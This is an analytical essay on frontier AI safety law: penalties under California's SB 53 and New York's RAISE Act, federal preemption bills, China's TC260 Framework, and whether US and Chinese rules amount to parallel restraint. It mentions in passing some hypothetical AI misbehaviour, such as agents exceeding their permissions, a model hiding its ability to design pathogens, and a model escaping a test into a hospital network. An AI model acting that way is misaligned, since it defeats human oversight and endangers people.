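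New York has a separate penalty for developers that fail to file a disclosure statement or leave false information in it uncorrected. After notice and a hearing, the new office in the Department of Financial Services can charge them $1,000 a day. A full year would total $365,000, plus any unpaid share of the office's expenses. The act also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This is the closest either state comes to requiring a licence, although a company can comply by filing a form and paying its share of the office's expenses.

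### The fines compared with revenue

A large developer must have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is always less than 0.2 percent of its previous year's revenue. The table shows how this share falls as revenue grows.

| Annual revenue | $1 million fine | $3 million fine | Time to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | About 18 hours |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.03% | About 53 minutes |
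| $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.006% | About 11 minutes |

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a training run costing $170 million, the earlier estimate for 10^26 operations, the maximum would have been about $17 million for a first violation and $51 million for a later one. The present maximums are the same for every large developer, however much its models cost to train.

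Small fines are probably enough to get companies to do the paperwork. Summarizing a completed assessment costs far less than $1 million, and few companies would risk a public lawsuit to avoid it. The fines are a much weaker deterrent when compliance is expensive. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue has promised in its framework not to release a model until outside biologists have tested it, and the tests are running a month late. If the model would bring in a tenth of the company's revenue, a month's delay would cost about $83 million, while the maximum fine in California for breaking the framework is $1 million.

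The company would have other reasons to wait. The attorney general's complaint would probably become public, and customers or injured people might use it in their own lawsuits. But these reasons depend on someone discovering the broken promise, and they would be similar even if the fine were zero.

### Who can bring a case

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries but cannot fine a company that fails to send them.

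SB 53 does not mention court orders to stop a release, but it leaves existing remedies in place, so the attorney general might be able to seek such an order under another law. California's Unfair Competition Law allows courts to stop unlawful business practices, which would arguably include a developer repeatedly ignoring its own framework. New York's attorney general can similarly seek court orders against persistent illegality in business, and the amended RAISE Act also preserves existing remedies. Nobody has yet tested these arguments against a frontier developer.

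New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue over violations. It also allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. If a criminal used a model in an attack, for instance, the developer could blame the criminal, or another company that had removed the model's safeguards. A victim could still sue under ordinary negligence law, perhaps using the developer's framework as evidence of the precautions it knew it should take.

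California lets one private group sue, namely covered employees whom a frontier developer punishes for reporting a danger. They can also ask for a temporary order and recover attorney's fees. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A company that dismissed a safety researcher two weeks after a complaint and cited a budget cut would need good records of that cut. These rules apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to face the act's fines.

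### New York's new office

New York's Department of Financial Services mainly supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to requiring regular filings. Its new AI office can make rules to carry out the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The act gives three examples: information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office. A rule on follow-up information could matter a great deal, because a report filed within 72 hours will often contain little about the incident's cause.

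The office can impose the daily penalty for missing disclosure statements itself, but the larger fines require a lawsuit by the attorney general, who has set up an AI unit to enforce the act.

Large developers pay for the office in "pro rata shares", although the act does not specify how the shares are calculated. If the office cost $12 million a year and eight companies paid equally, each would owe $1.5 million. A law-abiding company could therefore pay more each year than the maximum fine for a first violation. The advantage of this arrangement is that the office's budget can grow with its work and does not depend entirely on taxpayers, but it also gives the companies a reason to object to new hiring.

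California has no equivalent charge, and its Office of Emergency Services has no general authority to demand more from developers.

### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 by early December 2026. New York cannot bring a case under its own act until the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The absence of an enforcement case is weak evidence that companies are complying. SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months, and the attorney general could have settled minor problems privately by letter. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country, so officials have no earlier cases to help them judge whether a document is compliant or how severe a violation is.

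Two events could plausibly have led to a case. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which would be one of the four violations if true. OpenAI denied it, and no public lawsuit followed. The Hugging Face breach did not lead to a case for failure to report either, because California decided that OpenAI had no duty to report it. That outcome is therefore better evidence of how an incident is defined than of whether the attorney general is willing to sue.

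### The federal government's campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving money that a federal broadband program does not spend on building networks.

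A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. It could argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act burden interstate trade, or that making a company publish its views on catastrophic risk is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The second argument seems more serious because both laws consist mostly of disclosure requirements. The states could reply that they already require companies to publish facts about food, drugs and investments, but a company's description of how it "approaches" catastrophic risk is less plainly factual than a list of ingredients.

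The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over either act so far. The federal government has concentrated on state laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. A federal proposal in July 2026 specifically mentioned a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August, the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

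In November 2026, the department announced another AI task force, separate from the one aimed at state laws. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the new group will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Its work might cover a criminal who used a model to attack a hospital, but probably not a developer that published a poor risk summary.

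California's legislature prepared for federal challenges in the text of SB 53. The act does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. For example, a company whose Pentagon contract forbade it to disclose a certain test could leave that test out of its report but would still have to publish the rest. Both states' acts are also severable, so a court could strike down the duty to publish frameworks and leave incident reporting in force.

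Few large developers could easily lead a constitutional challenge. OpenAI, for example, asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, so it would struggle to argue a few months later that the existing version was intolerable. The federal government could bring a challenge without this difficulty.

### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress can override state laws much more reliably than a lawsuit can. On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) circulated a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

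Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Like the state acts, the bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its requirements, which vary with the developer's size: model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and continuing risk assessments. The audits would go beyond SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

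The July version would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, outside audits and disclosure of risks, which are the main subjects of the state acts. California might argue that SB 53's duties would survive because they already existed when the bill appeared and so are not "new". New York could say that its act was also already law, but the act's duties do not begin until 2027, and any later rules from its new office would look very much like new obligations.

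On 19 November, Trahan's office published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which keeps state laws in force if they protect the public more than the federal law does. Ceiling preemption would override those laws. For example, if the federal act gave developers seven days to report a critical safety incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would stay in force under a floor but not under a ceiling. California's 15-day deadline would make little practical difference in either case, because companies would have to meet the shorter federal one.

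It is harder to say which law is more protective when they differ in several ways. A federal law might set a later deadline than New York's but require reports of near misses, which New York's does not. A court could compare the deadlines and definitions separately and keep the stricter rule on each, or it could compare the reporting systems as a whole. Trahan had not released the revised bill's full text by 29 November, so it is unclear how the bill would handle this.

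The technology industry wants a single set of national AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

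This argument is weak for laws on catastrophic risk. California's and New York's acts share their definitions, their thresholds and most of their duties, so a company can use nearly the same documents in both states. Complying with the remaining differences, such as deadlines and New York's disclosure statement, costs very little compared with training a frontier model. A federal law would still be more valuable, because it would cover developers wherever they were and federal officials could draw on classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that state officials seldom see.

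A safety advocate might reasonably accept a ceiling in return for compulsory audits, since neither California's nor New York's act imposes those on frontier developers. But Congress might then fail to update the law as models changed, and the states could no longer do so. A floor would let states keep updating their own laws, which is probably why the industry likes it less. The bill will expire if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

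### The White House commitments

The federal government's main step on catastrophic risk in 2026 was a voluntary agreement, which Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its official name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports.

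*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The accord has no penalty. Its text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later, although Trump had promised earlier that day never to "stifle" the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the event that people were still discussing how to address the risks.

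Rugaber and colleagues interviewed experts who disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said it aimed to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

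The accord alone gives officials nothing to enforce, as Jia and Pascal point out, and some of the companies had already promised or taken similar steps. But the state acts could give parts of it legal force. If a large developer writes the promise of an external audit into its frontier AI framework, California's attorney general can sue it for skipping the audit. A company that leaves the promise out might still break the ban on misleading statements if it announces that an independent auditor checks its controls on catastrophic risk when none does. To avoid these consequences, a company could keep the accord out of its framework and describe its audits vaguely.

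### How the Framework's advice can become binding

Chinese regulators cannot fine a company just for departing from the Framework, but the Framework's content can become binding if the government puts similar requirements into a law, regulation or mandatory standard. A recommended standard can also become hard to avoid if officials use it to decide whether to allow a product on the market.

Labelling of AI-generated content is the clearest example of advice becoming law. In version 1.0, published in September 2024, TC260 called for rules and standards on visible labels and on hidden labels in a file's data. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. A company that offers an AI video generator in China now has to mark the videos for viewers and record their origin in the file. But the CAC published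 draft labelling measures within days of version 1.0, so TC260 was probably describing a plan that regulators had already made.

TC260 has been preparing standards on many other parts of the Framework. In January 2025 it released a draft plan for a system of AI safety standards, and that April the authorities published recommended standards on the security of generative AI services, training data and data labelling. The plan places no obligations on companies because it only lists standards to write, each of which still has to be drafted and approved before anyone can apply it.

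The rules on launching a chatbot show how a voluntary document can have practical force. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before offering the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion. TC260's technical document of early 2024 set out how to do the assessment. Testers needed a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers they sampled had to be acceptable. Although the document was not a law, a company that ignored it was likely to have trouble registering its chatbot.

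That document also told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to models that could help make malware or biological and chemical weapons. But the 31 risks it listed for testing concerned political content, discrimination, unfair business practices, individual rights and accuracy, so a company could pass all the numerical tests without anyone finding out whether its model could help make a biological weapon.

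### Which Chinese rules deal with catastrophic risk

The May 2026 policy document on AI agents comes closer to the Framework's concerns about control, but its requests to developers deal more with agents overstepping their authority than with agents escaping human control. The document is also only policy guidance and sets no fines.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has addressed the subject through testing. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, runs an AI safety benchmark with an industry alliance. A benchmark can show that a model is dangerous, but a bad score has legal consequences only if another rule provides for them.

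Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article that covers AI safety. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and a company would not violate it by releasing a dangerous model.

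Other parts of the amended law do bind companies. A network operator that neglects its security duties can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are especially serious, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. This is somewhat more than California's maximum per violation, but the fine is for failing to protect a network, whether or not AI was involved.

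The table separates these instruments by legal force and subject.

| Chinese instrument | Binding? | Main subject | Connection with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | No | AI risks of every kind | Discusses cyberattack and loss of control |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes | Content, data and users' rights | Very little |
| Labelling measures and standard (2025) | Yes | AI-generated content | None |
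| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures (2025) | Yes | Damage to networks and data | Only through the damage |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Yes | Network security | General duty of the state to monitor AI risk |
| Policy document on agents (2026) | No | Permissions and behaviour of agents | Covers agents that exceed their permissions |

China's binding rules mainly cover content, data and networks. Chinese officials have directly addressed dangerous capabilities and loss of control mostly in non-binding documents. General criminal law covers people who build weapons or attack computer systems, but it normally applies only after someone has tried to do so, and it does not require developers to look for the danger beforehand.

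### Whether regulators use the Framework as a yardstick

Wen Yuheng's view that regulators can assess companies against the Framework is plausible. The CAC supervises the most important AI products in China and can delay or suspend a public service, so a company that depends on its approval has reason to follow advice from a committee the CAC controls. The 2024 technical document had already served as a practical test for chatbots without becoming a law.

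On the sceptical view, China does not enforce safeguards against catastrophic risk, whatever the Framework recommends. No published case appears to show Chinese regulators punishing a developer because its model could help make a weapon or might evade human control. The Framework also gives officials little to measure. The 2024 document specified how many questions testers had to ask and how many answers had to be acceptable, but version 3.0's principle on preventing loss of control includes no comparable test. China's lack of routine professional safety testing makes this problem worse.

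Regulators could also apply the Framework informally. An official might ask a company how it isolates its agents and, if dissatisfied with the answer, delay a product until the company made changes. Such pressure could work faster than a $1 million fine and frighten companies more, and outsiders would rarely hear of it. The lack of published cases is therefore weaker evidence that regulators are not applying the rules in China than it would be in a country where the state has to sue.

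The yardstick view seems right for content, where there are binding rules, numerical tests and a registration process. For catastrophic risk, it describes something regulators could do, but there is little evidence that they have done it. Regulators also have the most power over services offered to the Chinese public. The CAC would have fewer occasions to intervene if a laboratory kept a dangerous model for its own research, or released the weights without running a service.

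American and Chinese enforcement powers have nearly opposite weaknesses. California's attorney general can sue over a false or missing document about catastrophic risk, but cannot use SB 53 alone to take a dangerous model off the market. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can suspend a chatbot over its political output, but has published no test for when a model's pathogen-related capabilities are too dangerous.

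## Whether the overlap amounts to parallel restraint

Two rivals practise parallel restraint when each limits its own developers for its own reasons and the limits cover the same dangers. This requires no treaty and little trust. For example, two neighbouring countries might each ban leaded petrol to protect their own children, without consulting each other. If China and the United States already treat catastrophic AI risk this way, companies have a weaker argument that they should be spared rules because foreign competitors face none.

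The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Both sides name the same catastrophes.
2. Both ask developers for similar precautions.
3. The precautions change what developers do.
4. Each side would keep its precautions whatever the other did.

No prominent author seems to defend all four together. Sheehan and Singer's reading of the Framework supports the idea that China would act alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, has collected evidence that Chinese leaders worry about the same dangers, but it wants China and the United States to coordinate.

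### Whether both sides mean the same dangers

TC260 and the two state legislatures all name weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks, though they define these risks differently. For several years, Chinese leaders have also spoken about control of AI. The table lists official statements collected in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Position |
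|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the United Nations | People must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" |
| October 2023 | Foreign Ministry | Supports discussing an international institution to govern AI, within the United Nations |
| November 2024 | President Xi Jinping, with President Joe Biden | AI should not control nuclear weapons |
| January 2025 | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang | "Reckless competition among countries" will lead to an obvious but neglected disaster |
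| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | Countries should agree on a global governance framework as soon as possible |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Countries must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control" |

These statements are good evidence that senior officials consider the subject important. In the July 2026 speech, Xi also called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Two months later, TC260 included the same four items in version 3.0's principle on loss of control, so the Framework's language matches what the leadership says in public.

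The statements are weaker evidence of restraint. MIRI chose them to show that China wants to coordinate. Most call for rules that did not yet exist, and none describes a limit that a Chinese company already obeys. Ding's remark counts against the argument, because it implies that countries were already competing recklessly. MIRI also quotes scientists such as Yi Zeng, who told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, but these scientists do not make government policy.

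Chinese officials may also rank the dangers differently. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, Channing Lee notes that Chen began with political security and warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could trigger unrest. Lee argues that Americans mostly debate safety versus speed, while the main Chinese debate is about control versus speed, and asks whose control Xi has in mind when he calls for "human control". Sheehan and Singer similarly describe AI that escapes human control as also escaping the Communist Party's control.

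The difference matters in some cases. A model that obediently helped a user spread false rumours about a leader would alarm Chen's ministry, but would pose no catastrophic risk under SB 53. But a model that hid its ability to design pathogens should worry officials in both countries. The first premise is therefore true of the dangers the texts name, though we can infer little from it about which dangers officials would deal with first.

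### Whether precautions have changed what developers do

The second premise is partly true. TC260 recommends testing, security and emergency planning, while the states require large developers to publish how they handle these subjects. Both China and the states leave independent testing largely up to the company. The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed placing monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates, although Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments.

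There is much less evidence that any of this has changed conduct. SCSP reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Other Chinese firms later joined a domestic pledge. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Shanghai AI Laboratory has written a risk framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". But Lee thinks a Chinese developer's most immediate worry is usually breaking regulations, especially on politically sensitive content, rather than crossing a future capability threshold.

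American developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to. No public case appears to show that the Framework or either state act led a company to delay or withhold a model. Moonshot filtered the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but nothing links that decision to TC260's advice.

Researchers could test the premise by comparing what the same companies did before and after a rule took effect. Suppose large American developers commissioned twice as many outside tests in 2026 as in 2025, while frontier developers below the revenue threshold commissioned no more than before. SB 53 would be a plausible cause. Without the comparison with smaller developers, the increase might be only because more capable models need more testing. The same study would be harder in China, because the Framework sets no compliance date and some developers keep their results private.

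### Whether each side would act alone

Sheehan and Singer's account gives the best support for the fourth premise. They see China as using version 2.0 to lead by example, but "not laying the groundwork for any specific international agreement on AI." TC260 wrote its advice mainly for Chinese ministries and developers, and that advice does not depend on an American response. The duties in California's and New York's acts do not depend on what China does either. Sheehan and Singer published their judgement in 2025, however, and TC260 may have become somewhat more interested in joint governance by version 3.0.

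Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, argues that both countries also have their own reasons to pursue stronger governance that balances innovation, national security and risk prevention (Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*). The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers who hold this view will tend to regard precautions as a normal part of developing AI rather than as a concession to a rival. But they also have less reason to accept a precaution that would stop development altogether.

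A government should keep a precaution whatever its rival does if the safety it gains at home outweighs the ground it loses to that rival. Removing nerve agent recipes from training data probably passes this test, because it requires little sacrifice and protects the country's own citizens from terrorists. Holding back a leading model for six months might fail it, since the rival could use the time to catch up. If both countries held back, neither would lose much ground, but they would have to agree to do so and find a way to check each other's compliance.

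Events in autumn 2026 suggest that neither the Chinese nor the US government would accept the more burdensome measures on its own. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", according to SCSP. Before meeting Xi, President Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position.

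Each government also treats the other country's models as a threat. Chen wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and recommended building up domestic technology as part of the response. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both officials treated the rival's progress as a reason to build more. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for precautions that barely slow development, but doubtful for those that slow it substantially.

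### Objections and replies

The California and New York acts reach the leading American developers, which all want customers in both states. Critics can object that these states are not the United States government. Neither can conclude a treaty with China, and the Trump administration opposes many state AI laws. But it matters little for what the companies must do which legislature wrote the rules.

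This reply works as long as the state acts survive, but Congress could override them, which might increase restraint. The House draft of June 2026 would have preempted state laws, but it would also have required large developers to address "catastrophic" risks as well as disclose them, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Senate negotiators wanted to go further, with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. If Congress overrode the state acts without adopting such duties, the American half of the parallel would largely disappear.

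Another objection is that the Framework is only guidance. Wen Yuheng says regulators may still use it as a benchmark, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. According to The Straits Times, a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. These are reasons to expect restraint later, but the advice on catastrophic risk had not become binding by December 2026.

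Disclosure also does not limit what a model can do. Supporters of the acts can reply that publicity puts pressure on companies and that companies must keep the promises in their frameworks, but each company decides what to promise. The objection seems right if "restraint" means a ceiling on capability. China's Framework sets no such ceiling either, so the two sides could at most share restraint in how companies build and release powerful models.

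Finally, both governments put development first. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk. Under its "AI+" initiative, the Chinese government aims for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

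One answer is that growth and safety often go together. Airlines want to sell more tickets every year and still ground aircraft with faulty engines. Wen argued similarly in China Daily that AI innovation without safety could become destructive. The airline comparison is useful when engineers know how to fix the fault. If making a model safe required a long delay, the laboratory's government would have to choose between safety and speed, and neither government has shown that it would choose safety.

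### Similar wording, similar conduct and coordination

Two countries can publish similar documents without acting alike, and they can act alike without acting together, so each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | Both sides' texts name the same dangers and precautions, and the terms mean the same in both languages | Fairly strong for dangers, weaker for precautions |
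| Similar conduct | Developers in both countries test, delay or restrict models in comparable ways | A few examples, mostly of testing |
| Deliberate coordination | The governments agree on a measure, and each can see whether the other carries it out | A dialogue, an incident channel and a statement on military decisions |

Similar wording can have causes other than parallel restraint. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and experts in both countries read much of the same research. Translation can also make texts look more alike than they are. As SCSP points out, the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so an English reader may see a concern with accidents where a Chinese official also sees a concern with political stability.

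Similar conduct also does not prove that the governments caused it. Chinese and American companies might both test their agents because customers won't buy software that deletes their files. To show parallel restraint, researchers would need examples of developers giving up something they wanted, such as an early release, because of their own country's rules or advice.

Coordination began in September 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's English report uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

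Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen that November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could eventually make their precautions more alike. For now, the agreement is about sharing information, and SCSP notes that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control.

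Bessent did report one agreement about limits, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He first said it covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered major military operations, a much narrower promise. It also binds armed forces, whereas the Framework and the state acts address developers. Krasodomski (2026) writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that global guardrails against loss of control would still require both countries' support.

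The incident channel could produce the clearest evidence of coordination, but it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's model escaped from a test and entered an American hospital's network. If Beijing warned Washington before the hospital noticed, the channel would have worked. But the laboratory would first have to tell Beijing, and Chinese rules may not clearly require that if the model had done little damage.
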